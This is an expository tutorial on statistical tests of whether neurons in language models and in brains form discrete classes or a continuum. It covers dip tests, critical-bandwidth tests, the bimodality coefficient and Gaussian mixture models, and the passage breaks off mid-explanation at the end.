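# Testing whether neurons fall into discrete classes or lie on a continuum

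## What a class of neurons is, and what a continuum is

Researchers often sort the neurons of a neural network into types, such as neurons that respond to one letter of the alphabet or neurons that make a certain set of words less likely. These types are discrete classes if the neurons fall into groups with almost nothing between them. If the neurons' properties vary by degrees instead, the neurons lie on a continuum, and researchers choose where to divide them into types.

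Neuroscientists have long had the same problem with brain cells, and several of the tests now used on artificial networks come from neuroscience. The answers differ between tissues. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2025) describes discrete functional types as well established in the retina. But none of the earlier attempts it reviews produced well-separated clusters in mouse visual cortex, and it was unclear whether the models were too weak or the cortex has no such types.

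### The units: neurons and features

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long vector for each token, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer adds to this vector twice, once through attention, which moves information between tokens, and once through a feed-forward layer (MLP), which processes each token separately.

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. In the notation of Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, neuron $j$ has the activation

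$$a_j(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}^j \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_{\text{in}}^j),$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the normalised residual stream and $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity that passes large positive inputs almost unchanged and flattens large negative ones to about zero. The neuron then adds $a_j \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^j$ to the stream. The input weights therefore determine which inputs activate it, and the output weights determine the direction in which it pushes the stream. Many recent models have gated neurons with a third weight vector. There, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out, the activation is a product of two terms, one from the gate weights and one from the linear input weights.

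A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained after the first, to rebuild a layer's activity $\mathbf{x}$ from a small number of active units. In the standard form, given in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an encoder computes $\mathbf{f} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$ and a decoder computes the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$. An SAE feature is one entry of $\mathbf{f}$ together with its column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. An SAE usually has far more features than the layer has dimensions. The GPT-2 autoencoders in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) have about 32,000 features for a 768-dimensional stream.

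### From a population to a table

To test whether neurons form classes, a researcher first builds a table with one row per neuron and one column per property. Each row is a neuron's property vector, and if the table has $p$ columns, each neuron is a point in a $p$-dimensional space. *Beyond the frontiers of neuronal types* (Battaglia, Karagiannis and colleagues, 2013) used a table of 200 neurons from rat cortex with 43 columns, including electrical measurements and molecular markers. Gurnee and colleagues computed a table for one GPT-2 model with 98,304 rows and eight columns.

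Four of those eight columns are activation statistics collected over 100 million tokens: the mean, skew and kurtosis of the neuron's input to the nonlinearity, and the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero. (Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are; a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.) The other four come from the weights alone: the input bias, the cosine between input and output weights, the combined size of the two weight vectors, and a kurtosis that is high when the output weights act strongly on a few words of the vocabulary.

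Tuning coefficients are another kind of property. A researcher varies some quantities in the input and fits each neuron's response $r$ as a weighted sum of them,

$$r = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots,$$

and the fitted $\beta$s become the neuron's row. A column can also hold a causal effect, which requires an intervention. Gurnee and colleagues changed the activations of single neurons and found some that raise or lower the model's uncertainty about the next token. For SAE features, *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* describes subtracting the chosen features' contributions from the residual stream at every token and leaving the rest of the stream in place.

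The choice of properties to measure limits what any later test can find, because two groups that differ only in an unmeasured property look like one. Preprocessing can also hide classes. Gurnee and colleagues report each property as a percentile among the neurons of the same layer, which allows comparison across layers and models. But percentile ranks are evenly spaced however large the gaps between the original values, so a search for classes has to start from those values.

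Suppose every neuron draws its colour and motion coefficients independently from the same bell curve around zero. In a large population, the two columns of coefficients are then nearly uncorrelated, and a decoder can recover colour and motion along nearly perpendicular axes of population activity. But the rows, one per neuron, still form a single cloud. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) makes the general point for cortex that separable readouts are not evidence of separate cell classes.

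### Four states of a population

Here, a class is a group of neurons separated from the rest by a region of property space that holds few or no neurons. A continuum is a population whose properties vary by degrees, with no sparse region between kinds. Some cases are harder to classify, as a toy example in *An unsupervised map of excitatory neuron dendritic morphology* (Weis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows. The example considers a single property whose values come from two normal distributions, called components, with means at −1 and 1. Half of the neurons come from each component. The example then widens both components.

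At a standard deviation of 0.3, the density has two local peaks, or modes, and halfway between them it falls to less than 1 per cent of its height at the peaks. These are separated classes, so anyone who looks at the histogram will put the boundary in the same place, and hardly any neurons will fall on the wrong side.

At a standard deviation of 1.2 the dip has disappeared. The density now has a single mode at zero, a value that is typical of neither component. This is the state of overlapping components with a single mode. Two processes did generate the values, so a statement that there are two components is true, but the best possible cut still puts about 20 per cent of the neurons on the wrong side. There are no classes here, since no sparse region exists. (When exactly the second mode vanishes is a matter for the next section.)

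In a continuum with dense spots, neurons spread along a range, with more of them at some values than at others, and the stretches in between stay well populated. *Inter- and intra-animal variation in the integrative properties of stellate cells* mentions the idea of a cell type whose members cluster along a line in property space instead of around a point. Dense spots on such a line can produce their own modes, so counting modes is not enough to distinguish a continuum from separate classes. At a standard deviation of 0.7, the toy mixture has two modes, and the density between them is about 71 per cent of the peak height. A continuum with two dense spots could have the same density curve. No test on this property alone could then distinguish the two, and the researcher would need another property or some knowledge of how the neurons came about.

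The remaining state is the homogeneous cloud, in which neurons scatter around one typical neuron. The cloud is densest towards the middle and has no long axis or second peak. If a clustering algorithm returns five clusters from such a cloud, it has divided a single group into five parts.

A population can be discrete at one level and continuous at another. *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex* suggests that the tree of cortical cell types resembles a banana tree with a few large leaves, because the families are distinct but the cells within each family vary continuously. Pooling can also hide whether a population is discrete or continuous. The work on stellate cells raises the possibility that an apparent continuum consists of a few discrete set points, blurred because the cells came from different animals. Mixing neurons from several layers or training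 runs in one table could have the same effect.

Whether a population is discrete or continuous is therefore, as Weis and colleagues put it, partly "a matter of degree". In the toy example, the density at the midpoint rises smoothly from under 1 per cent of the peak height to 71 per cent, and then further until the dip disappears, with no threshold at which the population stops having classes. Anyone who claims that classes exist has to state how low the density between them is and how low it must be for them to count as separate.

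### Why a cutoff always yields groups

Suppose 1,000 neurons lie evenly along a score from 0 to 1, with no clusters, and a researcher calls those above 0.5 type A and the others type B. The two types have mean scores of 0.75 and 0.25, and the label accounts for three quarters of the variance in the score. K-means, an algorithm that places $k$ centres and assigns each point to the nearest, will return nearly the same split with $k = 2$, which can look like independent confirmation. A significance test on the difference between the two means would give an extremely small p-value, but it would be worthless because the cut guaranteed the difference.

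Clustering patients can amount to discovering that people over 65 are older than people under 65, a point Harrell (2024) credits to Darren Dahly in *The Burden of Demonstrating Statistical Validity of Clusters*. Published neuron types often rest on a cutoff too, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no principled threshold" for the property they cut at 0.5. A cutoff can still be a sensible way to choose neurons for closer study, but it provides no evidence about the region around the cut, which is where classes and continua differ.

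### Null hypothesis, p-value and power

A test needs a null hypothesis, which is a precise statement of what the data would look like without classes. Suppose a researcher measures a property that runs from 0 to 1, suspects a gap in the middle, and decides before looking at the data to count the neurons between 0.4 and 0.6. The null hypothesis is that the neurons are spread evenly, so each has a one in five chance of falling in that range. The researcher examines 20 neurons and finds none there, a result that has probability $0.8^{20} \approx 0.012$ under the null hypothesis.

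That number is the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers usually reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. The calculation assumes the null hypothesis from the start and measures only how well the data fit it and the test's other assumptions. The result here therefore doesn't mean that an even spread has a 1.2 per cent chance of being true, a misreading that *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists as a common mistake. The assumptions can matter a great deal when, for example, values of a property such as kurtosis crowd at the low end and trail off in a long tail, which may leave the middle of the range almost empty even if there are no classes. The test would correctly reject an even spread, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude from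 this that there are two classes.

Power is the probability that a test detects classes when they exist. Suppose there are two classes, and the middle stretch holds 5 per cent of the neurons where an even spread would put 20 per cent. With a sample of 20, the test rejects only if the stretch is empty, because even one neuron there gives a p-value of 0.07. The probability of an empty stretch is $0.95^{20}$, so the test's power is about 36 per cent. With ten neurons it has no power, since even an empty stretch gives a p-value of 0.11. With 100 neurons its power is above 99 per cent.

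A bigger sample helps clustering methods less than this suggests. In *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2022) simulated data with known subgroups. They found that about 20 observations per subgroup were enough when the centres were far apart (an effect size of 4), and that adding observations to an already sufficient sample did not improve power. They counted data as clustered when a measure of separation passed a fixed threshold, and extra data do not move the subgroups further apart. Tests like the one with 20 neurons have the opposite problem when applied to a language model. With 98,304 rows, such a test will reject an even spread because of irregularities that nobody would call a gap, so the depth of the gap is a much better guide than the p-value.

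If the test does not reject the null hypothesis, the researcher has not shown that the neurons form a continuum. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* points out that a non-significant result may reflect a true null, a real effect that the study was too weak to detect, or something ambiguous. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a conventional p-value can provide evidence only against the null hypothesis. To support a claim that an effect is absent, he recommends confidence intervals, equivalence tests and Bayes factors, among other tools. In the running example, suppose 200 of 1,000 neurons fall in the middle stretch. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 17.5 to 22.5 per cent. This excludes 5 per cent, so it is positive evidence against a gap of that depth in that property and at that place, though another property may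 still separate the neurons.

### What depends on the answer

If classes are well separated, different methods should find the same number of types, whereas in a continuum the number depends on how finely the researcher divides it. Harris, Hochgerner and colleagues (2018), in *Classes and continua of hippocampal CA1 inhibitory neurons revealed by single-cell transcriptomics*, report that earlier work had proposed at least 23 classes of inhibitory neuron in one region of the hippocampus, while their own data from 3,663 cells gave 10 major groups that divided into 49 finer clusters. All of these numbers may be correct, but a count of 49 types means little unless the resolution used to obtain it is also given.

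Researchers also tend to describe a type through a few examples, often chosen because they score highest. This is safe if the members of the type resemble one another. As a rough check, Harrell suggests that more than four fifths of the members should lie closer to their own centre than one fifth of the median distance between centres. In the toy example with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 82 per cent do, so the classes just pass. When the evenly spread score is cut at 0.5, only 40 per cent do. A neuron at 0.51 then belongs to type A, but its nearest neighbours include members of type B, and an example from the top of the range would represent it poorly.

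A label should also predict something that the score it is based on does not. Suppose that removing a neuron changes the model's output by an amount proportional to its score. On the evenly spread population, the label A or B would account for 75 per cent of the variation in that effect. This would not be evidence for two types, because the score accounts for all of the variation and the label adds nothing once the score is known. Harrell proposes predicting an outcome from the labels, from each member's distances to the cluster centres, and from both together. If the distances still improve the prediction substantially once the labels are included, the labels omit relevant information and the graded score is the better description.

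## Gaps and modes in a single property

The simplest way to look for classes is to check whether the values in one column of the property table have a gap or a second mode. In the toy example of Weis and colleagues, a mixture of two equal normal components had two modes at a standard deviation of 0.7 but only one at 1.2. A short calculation gives the point at which the second mode disappears.

### When two components make two modes

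Put the means at $-m$ and $m$ and let both components have standard deviation $s$. Apart from a constant factor, the density is

$$f(x) \propto e^{-(x-m)^2/2s^2} + e^{-(x+m)^2/2s^2}.$$

Peaks and valleys can occur only where the slope is zero. Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging gives

$$x = m \tanh\left(\frac{mx}{s^2}\right).$$

The point $x = 0$ always solves this. The right-hand side has slope $m^2/s^2$ at the origin and flattens away from it. If $m \le s$, it meets the line $y = x$ only at the origin, so the density has one mode, at zero. If $m > s$, it is steeper than the line at the origin and crosses it once more on each side. The density then has a local minimum at zero and a mode on either side. Since the means are $2m$ apart, an equal mixture has two modes exactly when the means are more than two standard deviations apart.

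With means at −1 and 1, the number of modes changes at $s = 1$. At $s = 1.05$ there is one mode. At $s = 0.95$ there are two, at about ±0.52, but the valley between them is only 0.8 per cent lower than the peaks, too small a difference to see in a histogram.

Two groups of unequal size must be further apart than two equal groups to produce a second mode. If both groups have the same spread but one holds only 10 per cent of the neurons, the second mode appears when their means are about 3.3 standard deviations apart. If the smaller group holds half a per cent, the second mode appears at about 4.3.

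### Hartigan's dip test

The dip test works with the empirical distribution function $F_n(x)$, the share of neurons whose value is at most $x$. Plotted against $x$, it is a staircase that climbs from 0 to 1. If a density has one mode, its distribution function gets steeper up to the mode and flatter after it. A second mode makes the curve steepen again. Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, measure how far the staircase is from the nearest curve with a single mode:

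$$D = \inf_{G} \sup_x |F_n(x) - G(x)|.$$

Here $G$ can be any distribution function with a single mode. For each candidate $G$, the test finds the largest vertical distance from the data's empirical distribution function. The dip, $D$, is the smallest of these distances. It ranges from $1/(2n)$ to 0.25. Mächler points out in *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations* that the dip reaches 0.25 when half the values are 0 and half are 1.

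To get a p-value, the researcher draws many samples of the same size from a uniform distribution and finds the fraction whose dip is at least as large as the observed one. In large samples, the uniform produces large dips by chance more readily than other one-mode distributions because its density is flat, so the test seldom reports a second mode by mistake. But this makes the test very cautious with bell-shaped populations. Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal (2016), in *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass*, drew 500 samples of 1,000 values from each of ten one-mode distributions. At a nominal level of 10 per cent, the dip test rejected a single mode in at most 0.2 per cent of the samples.

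The dip expected by chance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of values. In Mächler's example with 63 values, a dip of $D = 0.0595$ has a p-value of 0.087. With 4,000 values, a dip of roughly 0.0075 would give about the same p-value.

### Silverman's critical bandwidth

Silverman's test, from 1981, estimates a smoothed density by placing a normal curve of standard deviation $h$, the bandwidth, on every value and averaging the curves. A very small $h$ gives almost every neuron its own peak, while a large $h$ gives the whole sample a single peak. The critical bandwidth is the smallest $h$ at which the estimate has only one mode. Well-separated groups need heavy smoothing before they merge, so a large critical bandwidth is evidence against a single mode. *Bump hunting with non-Gaussian kernels* explains that the method relies on normal curves because they ensure that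 the number of modes never rises as $h$ grows, which other curves do not guarantee.

A bootstrap decides how large is too large. The density smoothed at the critical bandwidth $h_1$ has only just one mode, and the test uses it as the null hypothesis:

1. Pick $n$ values from the data at random with replacement, and add normal noise of standard deviation $h_1$ to each.
2. Multiply them all by $(1 + h_1^2/\hat\sigma^2)^{-1/2}$, where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the sample variance, because the added noise has widened the sample.
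3. Find the critical bandwidth of this new sample.
4. Repeat several hundred times. The p-value is the share of new samples with a critical bandwidth above $h_1$.

In this form the test also rejects too rarely, and a few stray values close together in a tail can determine the critical bandwidth. Hall and York's 2001 version counts modes only inside an interval fixed in advance and corrects the bootstrap, which produces critical bandwidths that are too small. In simulations by Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues, this version mostly rejected at about the intended rate with 1,000 values, but for one of the ten distributions it rejected in 11.8 per cent of samples at the 5 per cent level.

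The same idea can test for any number of modes. A researcher starts with one mode and adds another each time the test rejects the current number. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues applied their own test to a standard example, the thickness of 485 stamps from a Mexican issue of 1872, and found four groups. A histogram had suggested two kinds of paper, and other statisticians had then found seven groups with Silverman's test. Ameijeiras-Alonso's team suspects that stray values in the right tail produced the extra groups. Their test uses the excess mass, which measures how much more of the data two intervals can capture above a given density than one interval can. It calibrates this measure with samples from a modified version of Silverman's smoothed density.

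### The largest spacing

A more direct approach sorts the values and looks at the widest gap between neighbours. The p-value of 0.012 for the 20 neurons in the introduction held only because the researcher had chosen the stretch before looking. Had the researcher searched for the widest gap and only then noticed that it was 0.2 wide, the calculation would have to include every place where such a gap could occur. For $n$ values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the probability that some gap between neighbours exceeds $t$ is at most

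$$(n-1)(1-t)^n.$$

With $n = 20$ and $t = 0.2$ this is 0.22 (the exact value is 0.21), so the same empty stretch is no longer surprising. With 1,000 neurons, even a gap of 1% of the range has a p-value of about 0.04.

But these numbers hold only for an even spread. In 1,000 values drawn from an exponential distribution, which has one mode at zero and a long tail, the gap between the two largest values is on average about 13 per cent of the whole range. A spacing test with a null of evenly spread values would almost always find a significant gap in such data, so the null has to have the same kind of tail as the data. The test also depends on a single pair of neighbouring values, so a few neurons inside the gap can hide it, whereas the dip test uses the whole empirical cumulative distribution.

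### The bimodality coefficient

The bimodality coefficient avoids simulation altogether. In a large sample it is

$$BC = \frac{\text{skewness}^2 + 1}{\text{kurtosis}},$$

which is 1/3 for a normal distribution. A uniform distribution has no skew and a kurtosis of 9/5, which gives 5/9, or about 0.555, and users read anything above that as a sign of two modes. The reasoning is that two equal peaks have light tails and so a low kurtosis. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, trace the formula to a list of "Miscellaneous Formulas" in the manual of a statistics program. For small samples they give a version that replaces the kurtosis with the bias-corrected excess kurtosis plus $3(n-1)^2/((n-2)(n-3))$.

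The coefficient fails in both directions. An exponential distribution has a skewness of 2 and a kurtosis of 9, so it scores $(4+1)/9 = 5/9$, exactly at the cutoff. The exponential is a gamma distribution with shape 1, and for a general shape $a$ the coefficient is

$$BC = \frac{4/a + 1}{3 + 6/a} = \frac{a+4}{3(a+2)}.$$

At $a = 0.5$ this is 0.6, although the density has a single peak at zero and only falls from there. Two equal normal components pass the cutoff only when their means are more than about 3.7 standard deviations apart. The toy mixture at $s = 0.7$ scores 0.48 despite having two clear modes. Pfister and colleagues give four made-up samples of 100 values, in which a skewed sample with one peak scores higher than a similar sample with two.

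In *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process*, Freeman and Dale (2012) simulated how often skew causes false alarms. The coefficient passed the cutoff in 21 per cent of samples from a single population according to their text, but 14 per cent according to their summary table. They introduced skew by raising normal values to one of five powers, including 2. The square of a standard normal value follows a gamma distribution with shape 0.5, which probably explains many of the false alarms. Pfister and colleagues add that nobody can derive the coefficient's sampling distribution, so it has no proper significance test. A value above 5/9 is therefore no evidence for classes in properties such as kurtosis or firing frequency, which often have long tails.

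### Modes depend on the scale

Researchers often take logarithms of skewed properties before plotting them, which can change the number of modes. If $y = \ln x$, the neurons between $x$ and $x + dx$ occupy a stretch of length $dy = dx/x$ on the new scale. The number of neurons in the stretch is the same, so the densities must satisfy

$$f_Y(y) = f_X(x)\left|\frac{dx}{dy}\right| = x\, f_X(x).$$

The logarithmic histogram therefore shows $x f_X(x)$, which can peak where $f_X$ itself does not.

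Suppose half the neurons have firing frequencies drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 in 10,000 tokens, and the other half from one with a mean of 100 in 10,000. The raw density has only one mode, at zero, because the frequently firing neurons are spread thinly over a long range. On a logarithmic scale, the density has two peaks, near 1 and 100 in 10,000, and drops to about 19 per cent of the peak height between them.

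Taking logarithms can also remove a mode. Suppose that 5 per cent of neurons have values around 1 and 95 per cent around 20, and that in both groups the natural logarithm of the value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The distribution of the logarithms then has one mode, because the smaller group forms only a shoulder on the larger one. But the density of the raw values has two modes, near 0.4 and 7, because the few small values lie within a very short interval.

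Neither scale is the true one, so a researcher who reports two modes in a property should say which scale was used. The researcher should choose the scale before testing, for a reason that doesn't depend on the shape of the histogram, and report the result on the other scale as well. A range of values that contains no neurons is safer evidence because it stays empty under any change of scale that preserves order, although it may look wider or narrower.

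Firing frequency has further problems on a logarithmic scale. A neuron that never fires in the sample has a frequency of zero, which has no logarithm. Adding a small constant to avoid this piles all such neurons up at one value and creates a mode that depends on the constant and on how many tokens the researcher used. Neurons that fired once, twice or three times also form separate spikes at the low end. (Two-peaked histograms of SAE feature frequency come up in the section on features.)

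### How much data the tests need

*Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* applies the dip test to samples near the point where a distribution begins to have two modes. Each sample had 15,500 values from each of two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The p-value fell to about 0.05 only when the means were 2.4 apart, and at 2.5 it was below 0.01 in every case. At 2.4 the valley is about 9 per cent lower than the peaks, so the test does not detect a shallower valley even with 31,000 values.

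Freeman and Dale found that, in samples of 2,000 without skew, the dip test needed the group means to be about three standard deviations apart to detect bimodality when the groups were equal in size, four when the smaller group held 25 per cent of the sample, five at 10 per cent and seven at 5 per cent. Across all their simulations, the test gave no false positives but missed 35 to 42 per cent of the mixtures. Some of these misses were correct answers, because Freeman and Dale counted every mixture as bimodal, including those that had a single mode because their means were only one standard deviation apart.

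*Macros to Conduct Tests of Multimodality in SAS* (2018) cites earlier work for the claim that Silverman's test has more power than the dip test in moderate to large samples. In simulations by Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues, the dip test mostly had more power for samples of up to 200, unless Silverman's test was used with Hall and York's correction. The table gives the percentage of samples in which each test rejected a single mode at the 5 per cent level, for three of their bimodal densities.

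| Density | Values | Dip | Silverman | Hall–York | Their own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal halves, one of them very broad | 100 | 35 | 0 | 64 | 58 |
| | 200 | 49 | 3 | 91 | 75 |
| Two equal halves, far apart | 100 | 95 | 6 | 100 | 99 |
| | 200 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 95 per cent and a tight 5 per cent | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| | 200 | 0 | 37 | 100 | 28 |

Hall and York's test had an advantage here because the simulations supplied the interval containing the modes. Researchers also have such an interval when a property has natural limits, as a cosine does. Kurtosis has no upper limit, so they must choose the interval, and their choice can affect the result.

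### Rare classes

The dip test has zeros in the last two rows because the class is too small to raise the dip enough. A class that holds a share $p$ of the neurons can raise the excess mass by at most $p$. The excess mass for one mode is twice the dip, as *Multimode* (2018) notes, so the class can raise the dip by at most $p/2$, however far it lies from the other neurons. A 5 per cent class adds at most 0.025, but with 200 values the test needs a dip of more than about 0.033.

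A class of 20 neurons among 4,000, a share of 0.5 per cent, can add at most 0.0025 to the dip. That is about a third of the 0.0075 that gives a p-value near 0.09, so the dip test would normally miss these neurons even if they lay a hundred standard deviations from the rest. Roughly, a class among $n$ neurons needs at least $\sqrt{n}$ members for the test to detect it, which is about 60 among 4,000 neurons and about 300 among the 98,304 in Gurnee and colleagues' table. The bimodality coefficient does no better. If the 20 neurons lie ten standard deviations away, it is 0.34, almost the same as for a single normal distribution.

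One remedy is to test only part of the range, such as the 200 highest values. The dip test still works there, because cutting off part of a density with one mode cannot create a second mode. If the 20 neurons are all at the top, they make up 10 per cent of this smaller sample and can add up to 0.05 to the dip, which is enough to detect them. The researcher must choose the range before seeing the histogram, because otherwise they could place the cut to get the result they want.

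A spacing test can also work if it allows for the tail. In an exponential tail with mean 1, the gap just below the $k$ highest neurons is on average $1/k$ wide, and it exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-kt}$. A gap of at least 0.5 below the highest neuron therefore has a probability of 0.61 and is no evidence of a separate class. The same gap below the 20 highest has a probability of about 0.00005, which would be convincing even if the researcher had looked for a gap at a hundred positions. Wide gaps are more common in a tail heavier than an exponential one, so the researcher has to check the tail's shape first.

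### Testing many properties

Testing more properties makes a false alarm more likely. If the 43 properties that Battaglia and colleagues measured were tested independently, each with a false-alarm rate of exactly 5 per cent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 89 per cent. Testing eight properties separately in each of 24 layers makes 192 tests, and about ten would give p-values below 0.05 by chance. Trying both the raw and the logarithmic scale doubles the number of tests.

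The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so with 43 properties a p-value must be below $0.05/43 \approx 0.0012$. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm under 5 per cent, but it costs power. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues recommend controlling the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false alarms among the rejections. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $i$ for which

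$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M} \times 0.05.$$

It then rejects the null hypothesis for the properties with the $i$ smallest p-values. Suppose the smallest of 43 p-values are 0.0005, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.02, and the rest are above 0.1. The first three limits are about 0.0012, 0.0023 and 0.0035, so the procedure finds more than one mode in three properties, while Bonferroni finds more than one mode in only one.

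The bootstrap must use enough samples for a p-value to be able to fall below such limits. With 500 samples, the smallest p-value a researcher can properly report is 1/501, or about 0.002, so no property could pass the Bonferroni limit for 43 tests, however deep its gap.

Testing each property separately can miss classes, even when every property is tested and the results are corrected for multiple testing. On a plot of two properties, two long, parallel diagonal clouds can overlap on both axes and still have an empty strip between them. A weighted sum of the two properties would show the gap, but searching for the sum with the clearest gap is in effect running many tests. Researchers must therefore repeat the search on data simulated without classes to learn how large a gap it finds by chance.

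## Mixture models and graded models of the same neurons

A mixture model can find two diagonal clouds that overlap in every single property, because it describes all the columns of the table together. It treats the neurons as draws from $K$ components, usually normal distributions, and gives each component its own size, centre and shape:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{x};\, \boldsymbol{\mu}_k, \boldsymbol{\Sigma}_k).$$

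Here $\pi_k$ is the share of neurons in component $k$, and the shares add up to 1. The vector $\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$ is the component's centre, and the covariance matrix $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_k$ sets its width and tilt.

### Fitting a mixture

If a researcher knew which component each neuron came from, the best estimates would simply be the size, mean and covariance of each group. Since nobody knows this, the expectation-maximisation algorithm (EM) starts from a guess and alternates two steps:

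1. In the E step, it computes for each neuron $i$ the probability that the neuron came from component $k$, called the responsibility:
$$r_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{x}_i; \boldsymbol{\mu}_k, \boldsymbol{\Sigma}_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{x}_i; \boldsymbol{\mu}_j, \boldsymbol{\Sigma}_j)}.$$
2. In the M step, it recomputes each component's share, mean and covariance from all $n$ neurons, counting neuron $i$ with weight $r_{ik}$. The new share, for example, is $\pi_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_{ik}$.

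No round of EM lowers the likelihood, which is the probability density that the model assigns to the whole table. But EM can stop at a local maximum, so researchers run it from many starting points. They also set a minimum width for the components, because a component that shrinks onto a single neuron makes the likelihood infinite.

In the toy example with means at −1 and 1, a neuron at 0.2 belongs to the right-hand component with a probability of 0.99 at a standard deviation of 0.3, 0.69 at 0.7 and 0.57 at 1.2. Responsibilities near 0 or 1 do not by themselves show that the classes are separate, because with many columns they appear in a continuum too. Suppose neurons lie evenly along a hidden score from 0 to 1, and each of 100 columns records that score plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A mixture with centres at 0.25 and 0.75 in every column then assigns about 88 per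 cent of the neurons to one component or the other with a responsibility above 0.95. Each column adds a little evidence about which half of the range a neuron is in, so only neurons near the middle remain uncertain.

### Choosing the number of components

An extra component never lowers the best achievable likelihood, so the choice of $K$ needs a penalty. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

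$$\mathrm{BIC} = -2\ell + q \ln n,$$

where $\ell$ is the maximised log-likelihood and $q$ the number of free parameters. Lower values are better. For a single property, a second component adds three parameters (a mean, a standard deviation and a share), so it has to raise $\ell$ by more than $1.5 \ln n$. That is 10.4 nats, the units of the natural logarithm, for 1,000 neurons and 17.2 for the 98,304 neurons in Gurnee and colleagues' table.

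BIC's penalty hardly grows with sample size, whereas the gain in log-likelihood is proportional to it. If a second component improves the fit by only 0.001 nats per neuron, the total gain is 1 nat for 1,000 neurons but about 98 nats for 98,304. With a large enough sample, BIC therefore favors adding a component that describes the density's shape even slightly better, whether or not the components overlap.

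The integrated completed likelihood (ICL) adds a penalty for overlap. In its common form it is

$$\mathrm{ICL} = \mathrm{BIC} - 2\sum_{i}\sum_{k} r_{ik} \ln r_{ik}.$$

The added term is close to zero if every neuron clearly belongs to one component and large if many neurons could belong to several. For two equal normal components in a large sample, using the narrower components shortens the description of each neuron by $\ln(\sigma_{\text{all}}/s)$ nats, where $\sigma_{\text{all}}$ is the standard deviation of the whole population and $s$ that of each component. Stating which component the neuron belongs to adds $\ln 2$ nats. ICL therefore selects two components only if $\sigma_{\text{all}} > 2s$, or equivalently if their means are more than $2\sqrt{3}\,s \approx 3.5s$ apart.

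The toy mixture at $s = 0.7$ has a separation of 2.9, so in a large sample BIC selects two components but ICL selects one, even though the density has two modes. Researchers who define classes as groups with a sparse region between them should prefer ICL and report the BIC result as a description of the density.

### Testing one component against two

Some researchers also want a p-value. The natural statistic is $2(\ell_2 - \ell_1)$, twice the gain in log-likelihood from adding the second component. Under the null hypothesis, such a statistic usually follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per extra parameter. It does not for mixtures, because the second component's parameters have no meaning when that component is empty.

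A simple case shows what goes wrong. Let the null hypothesis be a standard normal distribution, and let the alternative move a small share of the neurons to a component centred on $\mu$ with the same spread. For a fixed $\mu$, the evidence for that component is roughly

$$Z(\mu) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i} \frac{e^{\mu x_i - \mu^2/2} - 1}{\sqrt{e^{\mu^2} - 1}},$$

which behaves like a standard normal variable in large samples. The share cannot be negative, so the test statistic is about $Z(\mu)^2$ when $Z(\mu)$ is positive and zero otherwise. That alone rules out the usual chi-squared reference, since half the values are zero. But the fit also searches over $\mu$, so the statistic is the largest such value over all positions. Positions a few standard deviations apart give almost independent values of $Z$, so every extension of the range is another chance of a false alarm. Hartigan showed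 in 1985 that the statistic grows without limit as the sample grows if nothing bounds $\mu$. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) notes that a simple limit exists when the mixing proportions are known, but that for general normal mixtures it is unknown or intractable.

The parametric bootstrap replaces the missing formula with simulation:

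1. Fit one component and two components to the data, and compute $2(\ell_2 - \ell_1)$.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the fitted single component.
3. Fit both models to the new sample, with as many starting points as before, and compute the statistic again.
4. Repeat $B$ times. The p-value is $(1 + b)/(1 + B)$, where $b$ is the number of simulated statistics at least as large as the real one.

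Another solution is universal inference, which *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models* (2024) credits to Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan. The researcher divides the neurons at random into two parts, $D_0$ and $D_1$, fits two components to $D_1$ to get $\hat\theta_1$, and fits one component to $D_0$ to get $\hat\theta_0$. Both fits are then scored on $D_0$:

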